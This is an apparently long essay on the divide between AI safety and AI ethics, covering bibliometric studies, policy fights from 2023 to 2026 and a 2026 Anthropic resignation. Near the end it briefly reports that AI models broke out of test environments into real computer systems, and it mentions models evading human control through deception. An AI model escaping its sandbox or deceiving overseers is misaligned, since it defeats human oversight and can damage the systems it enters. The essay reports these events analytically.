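Research papers are better evidence of how often the two camps attack each other than polls and search data, which don't record it. Anyone can check whom a paper's authors cite, criticize and work with. Two recent studies examined thousands of papers from AI safety and AI ethics and found that the fields have little to do with each other. One of the studies also found that open attacks are rare.

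### How papers treat the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are all those published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers, which include preprints, come from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and other organizations, and individual researchers.

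Every paper got two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper that never mentions the other field scores 1, and a paper mainly about it scores 4. Integration measures how far a paper brings the concerns of both fields together. A paper scores 1 if it stays within its own field or treats the other only as an opponent, and 4 if it builds a framework that serves both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores below 3 as low, which produces four modes of engagement:

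| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

(The table omits 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.)

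Overall, 95.4 percent of the papers were disengaged from the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics. Most of the rest mentioned the other field only in passing.

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 were ethics papers, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. One argued that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Another argued that attention to future threats obscures existing harms. Both criticize arguments or priorities, which doesn't require attacking anyone's character.

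The names of the modes are stronger than the scores justify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on making image recognition more reliable would count even if its authors had never heard of the dispute. They define radical confrontation as an effort to discredit the other side, but a careful rebuttal could also count if it discussed the other field at length without looking for common ground. The number of papers that attack people is therefore probably lower than 32.

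### A language model as judge

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, read each paper and assigned the scores. To check them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, along with 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was mediocre, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

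They then read the model's explanations wherever they disagreed with its scores, and changed their own scores if persuaded. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and the number of papers in the rare modes fell to 163. But the procedure accounts for part of the rise in kappa, since people who have read a model's explanations are more likely to agree with its scores. Scores from someone who had not seen the explanations would have been a better test.

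The check is also weak evidence about how many confrontational papers the model missed. Even if all 100 disengaged papers in the sample were correctly classified, the true error rate in that group could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. That would be about 100 papers, three times the number classified as confrontational. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the main result would hold, because moving 100 papers out of the disengaged group would still leave more than 92 percent of papers in it.

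### When confrontation is useful

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think confrontation can be useful. It can show that researchers are using different standards of evidence, for instance when one side estimates probabilities and the other studies how institutions cause harm. It can also expose how a field decides what counts as "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and how money influences that decision. They think it goes wrong when critics attribute bad intentions to the founders of AI safety, or when people dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers". By this standard, a critic can ask who funds a field, but shouldn't assume that the funding explains what its researchers believe.

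The papers that confront the other field and the papers that try to bridge the gap discuss much the same subjects. About 44 percent of each group discuss catastrophic risk and how to frame it, compared with 21 percent of the coexistence papers. Values are also an unusually common subject in both groups. A bridging paper might take a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, and discuss whose preferences it should use. A confrontational paper might cast doubt on whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target. The study included only 32 confrontational papers, so it could easily have missed real differences between the groups, but it gives no sign that critics avoid the subjects on which the fields could cooperate.

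Half of the confrontational papers address discrimination, exclusion or toxic content, compared with 35 percent of the disengaged papers. Differences in field may explain this gap, since most confrontational papers come from AI ethics, where discrimination is a standard topic, while about half of the disengaged papers come from AI safety. A fair test of whether confrontation draws attention to present-day harms would compare the confrontational papers with other ethics papers.

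### What the fields share

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, how to explain AI systems' outputs, what data companies use, how criminals might misuse AI, and where regulation falls short. Their purposes often differ. Ethics researchers may want an explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant challenge the decision, while safety researchers may want to see inside a model to monitor and control it. Other subjects appear mainly in one field's papers, such as facial recognition and the management of workers by algorithm in ethics, and self-improving AI in safety.

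Ignoring the other field can cause present-day harm even when neither side attacks the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalized groups. A developer who reads only about toxicity could use one of these methods and make the product less fair.

### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration rather than content. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The search returned many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to filter the results, which left 6,442. Two annotators checked a sample of 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

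Roytburg and Miller labeled a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, as ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed if it matched both. Of the papers, 45 percent were safety, 46 percent were ethics and 9 percent were mixed. They labeled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers, and then studied the 4,564 authors who had written at least two.

They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. This percentage is a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Suppose there are 100 collaborations between pairs of researchers:

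- 47 are between two safety researchers;
- 36 are between two ethics researchers;
- 17 are between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher.

Homophily is then (47 + 36) ÷ 100, or 83 percent. Safety researchers take part in 64 of the collaborations, and 47 of those, or 73 percent, are with other safety researchers. For ethics researchers the figure is 36 out of 53, or 68 percent. The counts are invented, but these two percentages are close to the published ones, which were 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics.

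The 100 collaborations have two places each, and safety researchers fill 111 of the 200 (47 × 2 + 17), or 55.5 percent. If people paired up at random, about 51 percent of pairs would come from the same camp (0.555² + 0.445²), well below the actual 83 percent.

Roytburg and Miller tested this more carefully with two null models, which simulate how the network would look if the camps made no difference. In one, they kept the network as it was but shuffled the authors' labels, to check whether any random division of these authors would produce the same result. In the other, they kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who worked with whom, to check whether a few people with a great many collaborators caused it. They ran each simulation 1,000 times and found far more homophily in the real network than chance could explain, which rules out both explanations.

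The method itself produces some homophily, and neither simulation corrects for it. Two people who always write about fairness together are both classified as ethics researchers because of the papers they share, and their collaboration is then treated as evidence that ethics researchers work mostly with each other. The separation may also reflect people's ordinary tendency to write papers with others who work on the same subject. To show that safety and ethics are unusually separate, researchers would have to compare them with other pairs of neighboring fields, such as computer vision and robotics.

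The 83.1 percent figure also obscures that many of the people behind it have published on both fields' topics. Just over half of the 4,564 authors were mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would count towards both of their labels. Every collaboration between the camps must therefore include at least one mixed author, so Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned mixed authors to one camp or the other when they calculated homophily. The keywords make it fairly easy to count as mixed, though. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "algorithmic audit" is on the ethics list, so a single paper about checking loan decisions could match both.

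Roytburg and Miller's summary also states that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the camps, but their detailed results are about authors rather than papers. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and 88.1 percent of these chains passed through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so almost any two groups drawn from this network would depend on a few well-connected people about as much as the camps do.

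The results for distance are similarly mixed. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5 percent expected by chance. But they connected only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

### How the samples differ

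| | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of ethics papers | Two ethics conferences | Twelve conferences |
| Sources of safety papers | An earlier collection, laboratories and individual researchers | The same twelve conferences |
| Preprints | Yes, for safety | No |
| How they assigned papers to a field | By where they found the paper | By keywords |
| What they measured | How a paper treats the other field | Who writes papers together |

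The samples overlap, because 1,349 of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's sample came from AIES and FAccT. Most of the rest came from mainstream AI conferences, where engineers publish technical work on bias or reliability without necessarily belonging to either camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample includes more work from organizations that focus on existential risk, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. These differences between the samples make it more credible that the fields work largely apart.

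Only Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study can distinguish silence from hostility. In a co-authorship network, two researchers who are hostile to each other look the same as two who have never met. *What holds AI safety together*, a network study of 200 safety papers, used co-authorship instead of citations because people cite both work they admire and work they want to refute.

### Silence in papers, quarrels elsewhere

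Research papers in AI safety and AI ethics, then, are much more likely to leave the other field unmentioned than to attack it. But scientists rarely disagree openly in papers on any subject. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* found signs of disagreement in only 0.31 percent of the sentences that cite other work in papers from 2000 to 2015. The rate was 0.61 percent in the social sciences and humanities and 0.06 percent in mathematics and computer science. AI ethics draws more heavily on the social sciences than AI safety does, so its greater share of confrontational papers may partly reflect the habits of those disciplines.

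Much of the silence between AI safety and ethics researchers probably has practical causes. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers from the two fields and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least. Bo and colleagues concluded from the interviews that the main barrier between the fields was a lack of access to knowledge and people, not disagreement about what matters. In the survey, researchers from different disciplines also largely agreed about how serious the dangers were, and rated both human extinction and biased decisions as high risks. However, most participants came through a conference that tries to bring the fields together, and people hostile to the other side are less likely to attend it.

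Attacks could still be a cause of the silence. A young researcher who has watched a feud on social media might decide that citing the other camp isn't worth the trouble, and readers of the paper would have no way to tell. If that were common, the fields should have grown further apart as the quarrel intensified in 2023. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found instead that the language of the two fields' papers became more similar over the years. This is only weak evidence against a chilling effect, because AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

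Papers are a poor guide to what people say elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study social media, or LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers do much of their arguing. This omission may make safety researchers look less combative than they are. Some of the harshest attacks on ethics researchers may also come from anonymous accounts and popular writers who never publish papers.

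Bristow and colleagues give examples of the accusations each side has made. People in AI ethics have claimed that the whole safety agenda is rooted in eugenics, while people in AI safety have dismissed algorithmic harms as "pet issues". Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references, partly to protect individuals. They believe the press and social media exaggerate the conflict, and fear that the exaggeration could become self-fulfilling if researchers start to see each other as enemies.

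Disagreement is much more visible in public argument than in research papers. *Why They Disagree (2025)* compared the arguments of different speakers on AI risk and found existential risk to be the most polarized topic, with 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another language model identify the positions taken in their 163 more engaged papers, it classified only 1.4 percent as rejecting a risk or a proposed remedy, about 71 percent as endorsing one and 26 percent as accepting one with conditions. The studies measured different things, and nobody checked the model's coding against independent human judgment, but the contrast is large.

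### Whether to bring the fields together

Roytburg and Miller want AI safety and AI ethics to become a single discipline. They propose joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields, and shared benchmarks that would test, for instance, whether a model both resists manipulation and treats different groups fairly. Each field could also use the other's methods. Safety researchers' techniques for looking inside models could help detect bias, and ethics researchers' experience of consulting affected communities could help decide which values an AI system should follow.

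Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue more modestly that the fields should work on shared problems, but they doubt that merging the communities or their philosophies is feasible or even desirable. Separate communities can pursue different ideas without compromising on each one, and some of their goals may be impossible to reconcile. In those cases, cooperation could weaken proposals for regulation that one side would otherwise press for.

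A merger would also probably be unequal. One of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said of the joint conference that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempt at bridging "didn't quite work this year". Bo and colleagues warn that unification imposed from above could lead to gatekeeping and the loss of distinct ways of gathering evidence. This matters for present-day harms because an ethics researcher who depends on safety organizations for grants and jobs has a reason to criticize them less. Bristow and colleagues think that only a minority reject bridging altogether, but report that some ethics researchers first want people in AI safety to acknowledge that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

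The independence of AI safety and AI ethics is most valuable when researchers use it to check each other's work, but most papers in either field never mention the other. The fields could, for example, cooperate on toxicity safeguards without merging. Safety researchers could develop a filter, and ethics researchers with their own funding could test whether it harms particular groups and publish the results even if they are embarrassing.

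## Policy disputes from 2023 to mid-2026

Politicians, lobbyists and campaigners have argued about extinction risk from AI far more openly than researchers do in their papers. Records of their disputes show who attacked whom, who repeated the attack, and often what happened to rules on present-day harms.

### Two open letters and an editorial

The Future of Life Institute published its call for a six-month pause on March 28, 2023. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), whose title refers to their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They objected that the letter addressed none of AI's ongoing harms, including exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also called the institute's longtermism, which gives great moral weight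 to people in the distant future, a "dangerous ideology".

That attack has little bearing on whether a pause was wise, since someone could want one because of dangers expected within a decade. But most of the statement is about present-day harms, and Techdirt reprinted the passage that lists them. Criticism of x-risk advocates probably got those harms into some news stories that would otherwise have covered only superintelligence.

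Despite the tone of the dispute, the two sides also agreed on some points. Gebru and colleagues endorsed the letter's proposal for watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, and its view that unelected technology leaders should not decide such matters for everyone. They wanted to go further by making companies disclose their training data and holding them accountable for what their products generate.

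Other critics worried about the letter's consequences. In a tweet that Techdirt quoted, Arvind Narayanan wrote that exaggerated fears would probably lead companies to lock down their models, making AI's risks harder to address. Techdirt predicted rules that would give control of AI to a few supposedly trustworthy companies. People who wanted less regulation soon made the same argument.

The extinction statement of May 30 was easier to attack. Its single sentence mentioned no present-day harm and proposed no rule. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). In June, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. It compared extinction talk to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that such talk helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case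 for regulation.

The philosopher Huw Price and Matthew Connelly answered within a month in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and Price followed with a journal article of his own, *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues there that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in every 10 million flights. Price treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger must therefore be extremely sure that it is tiny, and Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that sure.

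Price compares the editors to the NASA officials who dismissed engineers' warnings the day before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. He expects people who stand to lose from a warning to attack the character and motives of whoever gives it. He thinks a good institution should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the warning's credibility.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction isn't worth discussing, but a weaker one to *Nature*'s complaint about regulation, because a danger can deserve attention and still get too much of it. Price replies that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk and will waste less effort if they consider them together, but he doesn't examine what regulators had done. He also calls the recent polarization a "wholly unnecessary distraction" from some of the most important issues of our time, which is close to saying that the attacks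 do damage, but he names no issue that suffered. Price helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was defending his own field.

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) also urged people to discuss both kinds of risk. None of these articles concerned a particular bill, so their effect on present-day harms is hard to trace.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, was the first major American policy to follow the letters. Its coverage of ordinary harms suggests that talk of extinction had not captured the government. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), addresses fraud, privacy, surveillance of workers, and discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. It also covers AI models that could help someone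 make biological weapons or could evade human control through deception. It promised ways to label AI-generated content, which the pause letter and Gebru and colleagues had both requested.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that month that hypothetical harms were drawing resources and legislative attention away from existing ones, but she welcomed the order as "quite comprehensive". The order is hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians can take only one kind of danger seriously, though it might have done even more about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

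Critics were also investigating who advised politicians. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on existential risk, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had one. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relays the critics' fear that this network would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". This scrutiny was useful because voters have a reason to know who pays the people helping to write their laws. For comparison, Lazzaro noted that five large technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

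The story changed as other outlets retold it. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described a vast network funded by a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organization. Some years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* discussed the same fellowships alongside limits on selling advanced chips to China. The original critics had wanted stricter rules for technology companies, but readers of the later versions could easily conclude that AI regulation was a partisan project.

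President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. A further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's. The repeal removed the legal basis for both the protections against discrimination and the safeguards against dangerous models. The dispute between existential-risk advocates and their critics probably had little to do with the repeal. The Republican Party had promised it in its 2024 platform, saying that Biden's order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The second complaint fits the order's civil-rights provisions better than its provisions on weapons.

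### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of its four discussions of risk were about dangers related to extinction or loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said they did not mean to belittle bias or misinformation, but thought national laws and existing international talks could deal with them better.

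More than 100 organizations and individuals criticized the AI Summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signers included Amnesty International and trade union federations that represent tens of millions of workers, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). They complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks, while people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision or facing unfair profiling when they applied for loans. They also objected that the companies building the most advanced systems were helping to shape the rules.

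The letter mostly criticized the agenda and the guest list. Its signers argued that dealing with present-day harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", so an x-risk advocate could have signed it. Some critics attended, including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of the organizations behind the letter, who was there both days. In Kak (2023), *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, she warned ministers and executives that a handful of companies were becoming more dominant.

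Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, made the same complaint about priorities. Forrest (2023) reports in *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* that Clegg did not want speculation and "somewhat futuristic predictions" about AI's abilities to crowd out "proximate challenges". Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, agreed that Clegg was right to raise the risk to elections. But Clegg preferred regulating particular uses of AI to regulating the technology itself, and such rules would apply mostly to the people and businesses that use Meta's models. The argument about priorities therefore suited Meta, even though the civil-society groups that also made it wanted to reduce the power of companies like Meta.

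Five months after naming election disinformation as a present-day harm, Clegg still called for vigilance about it, but he also urged people to think of AI as a "sword" against bad content and credited it with a large fall in harmful posts on Meta's platforms (Landi, 2024, *AI can be ‘sword and shield’ against misinformation, Sir Nick Clegg says*). In *Meta's Nick Clegg Downplaying AI Election Fears*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond criticized Clegg's reassurance that little AI-generated political content had appeared so far, likening it to the reassurances some American states gave early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Clegg had become noticeably calmer about disinformation when he was no longer discussing it alongside extinction risk.

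Other people used the charge to oppose the kind of regulation the summit seemed likely to produce. On a Conservative website, Kuszynski (2023) complained in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism* that the summit's guests would go home worrying about "some sort of robot demiurge". She preferred that existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors. Andrew Ng suggested that large companies would find it convenient not to compete with open models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, Ng thought having no regulation would be better than adopting the proposals then on offer. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about extinction, which didn't fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies.

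### The British institute changes its name

The British government used the summit to launch an AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and the creation of child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Neither bias researchers nor x-risk advocates had asked for the whole change. It was clearly a loss for bias researchers, although the institute still covered some present-day harms. The new name also dropped the word "safety", which x-risk advocates had spent years trying to get governments to use.

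Politics outside the dispute explains the timing at least as well. A few days earlier, governments had met in Paris for a successor to the Bletchley summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a turn from caution to boosterism. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, criticized excessive regulation in a speech at the summit. The summit's declaration called for inclusive and sustainable AI, which gave some present-day concerns more room than they'd had at Bletchley, but Britain and the United States refused to sign it. The British government also wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington, and an institute that studied bias would do little to help with either.

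### California's SB 1047

California offers a better test because its legislature considered both kinds of rules in the same session. Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down the electric grid, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called these requirements the "bare minimum".

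On August 7, 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. She objected that it was heavily skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). To argue that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, she cited a paper led by Sayash Kapoor, who often writes with Narayanan about exaggerated claims for AI. Lofgren said she did not doubt Wiener's good intentions, and she supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers.

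Business groups took up the argument within two days. L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised Lofgren and complained that the bill neglected "misinformation, discrimination, and workforce displacement". CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, publicized her letter. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that on August 15, Lofgren and other California Democrats in Congress made much the same complaint in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. Andrew Ng told KQED that startups would have to hire lawyers to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

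After the bill passed, another coalition urged Newsom to consider a veto. Its letter, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and quoted research concluding that language models can't acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. This is a poor argument against SB 1047, because a model that learns nothing by itself could still help a criminal, and the bill was largely about that danger. Opponents of regulation can thus use skeptical researchers' findings about what AI can do, whatever those researchers think about regulation.

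Wiener replied to Lofgren on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He complained that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" with science-fiction fears, although the bill dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. He said California's legislature considers bills one at a time, so nobody should expect one bill to cover every danger. Of more than 50 AI bills introduced that session, about 30 were still pending, including bills on deepfakes, election advertisements and automated decisions. Wiener claimed that some of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 opposed some or all of those bills too. If that is true, their complaint about neglected harms was hardly sincere, but his letter did not name the companies.

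Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29 for reasons that only partly matched Lofgren's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for critical decisions or in high-risk settings, and a present-harms critic might well agree. But he also warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous, rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve", and agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

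In the 30 days before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks". One of them, SB 942, required large providers of generative AI to offer tools for detecting content their systems made. AB 2930, the bill on Wiener's list that dealt most directly with algorithmic discrimination, would have required companies to assess the effects of automated decision tools, but it died in the legislature. A business group worried about discrimination could have campaigned for it.

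The fight over SB 1047 may have taken attention that AB 2930 needed, or it may equally have protected other bills by keeping lobbyists busy. The record is compatible with both, and with the simpler explanation that businesses disliked AB 2930 because it would have applied to so many of them.

The two camps also worked together on SB 1047. Its co-sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent organization had published the extinction statement, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic justice. Both criticized Newsom's veto in statements published by the California State Senate. A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's more modest SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The following month he signed a law requiring safeguards to keep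 companion chatbots from encouraging suicide. In California, at least, passing a law on catastrophic risk didn't prevent legislators from passing one on a present-day harm.

### The fights over state AI laws

States had become the main source of American AI laws, so companies that wanted fewer rules asked Congress to block state laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband.

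The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws threatened both camps. States had passed few laws about catastrophic risk but many about deepfakes, automated decisions and the use of people's voices and faces. Civil-rights groups, unions, child-safety campaigners, musicians and AI safety groups opposed the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also objected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so quickly. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium.

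The coalition was weaker than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, and many opponents cared more about states' rights than about either kind of AI risk. Even after two years of accusations between the camps, though, x-risk advocates defended laws that mostly dealt with present-day harms. It helped that the coalition only had to block the moratorium, so its members didn't have to agree on whether extinction was likely or what a good federal law would contain.

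In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that suited it, and blamed the company for much of the push for state rules. Critics on the left had made similar charges of regulatory capture for years. Sacks used the charge against state regulation in general, although much of that regulation had nothing to do with Anthropic or extinction risk.

In late 2025, supporters of a national override of state AI laws tried and failed to add one to the annual defense bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, a clear example of a law aimed at present-day harms. In March 2026, the White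 House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state rules but still allow protections for children.

People who want to remove every state AI rule can also attack laws on biased software by claiming that AI fears are a corporate trick. But the administration objected to Colorado's law on different grounds, arguing that it could force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. It would probably have opposed the law even if nobody had accused Anthropic of using AI fears as a trick.

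Some x-risk advocates meanwhile looked for allies far outside both camps. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signers ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Prince Harry. People with little else in common could sign because the statement made only one demand. It did not directly help people harmed by biased software, but it also did not call for anyone to stop working on their behalf.

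### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of criticism

The disputes above are well known partly because people fought over them. They don't include bills that passed quietly, bills that died because a sponsor expected a feud and gave up, or alliances that never formed. For example, the list of groups that opposed the moratorium would leave out any group that stayed away because someone in the coalition had once called its members frauds.

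Bills that attract attacks on x-risk advocates also differ from other bills. Suppose a legislature considers 100 AI bills and the attacks have no effect on any of them. Twenty of the bills would cost large companies a lot, so lobbyists fight them and only a quarter pass. Half of the other 80 pass. Critics mostly notice the expensive bills, and attack the advocates behind 16 of those and 8 of the rest.

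| | Bills | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics attacked the advocates | 24 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 33% |
| Critics did not attack | 76 | 1 + 36 = 37 | 49% |

Someone who compared the two rows would conclude that attacks had defeated several bills, when lobbying alone had defeated them. The effect of the distraction argument on SB 1047 is hard to isolate for the same reason, because the bill also faced rich opponents, worries about open models and a governor who disliked its central threshold.

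The record is more reliable about how an argument spread. The L.A. Area Chamber named Lofgren and repeated her complaint two days after she made it, so it evidently took the wording from her. She probably did not cause the Chamber's opposition, because it also objected to the bill's undeveloped technical standards and could have opposed the bill for that reason alone.

Researchers could get better evidence by choosing the cases before they know the results. They could take every AI bill introduced in several states in one year, record from hearings and news coverage whether anyone attacked the supporters' motives, and compare bills with similar contents, costs and opponents. Comparing near-identical bills in two states would be better still, especially if a feud reached the news in only one of them. Even then, critics might have attacked in that state because the bill was already likely to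 fail.

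## The dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

Within about two weeks, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew almost every kind of attack made on existential-risk advocates. Some critics objected to his reasoning, while others investigated his funding or spread false details about his career. Governments also reacted quickly, so we can compare the attacks with the policies that followed.

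### The thread and the replies

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026).

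On the evening of September 8, Coxon posted seven messages on X. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports. He told the Wall Street Journal that humans could lose control of events by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

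Within hours, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of more than 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". The next day's news therefore had several sources, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) led with three researchers.

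By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the difference to the replies, since nobody senior at either company said Coxon was wrong.

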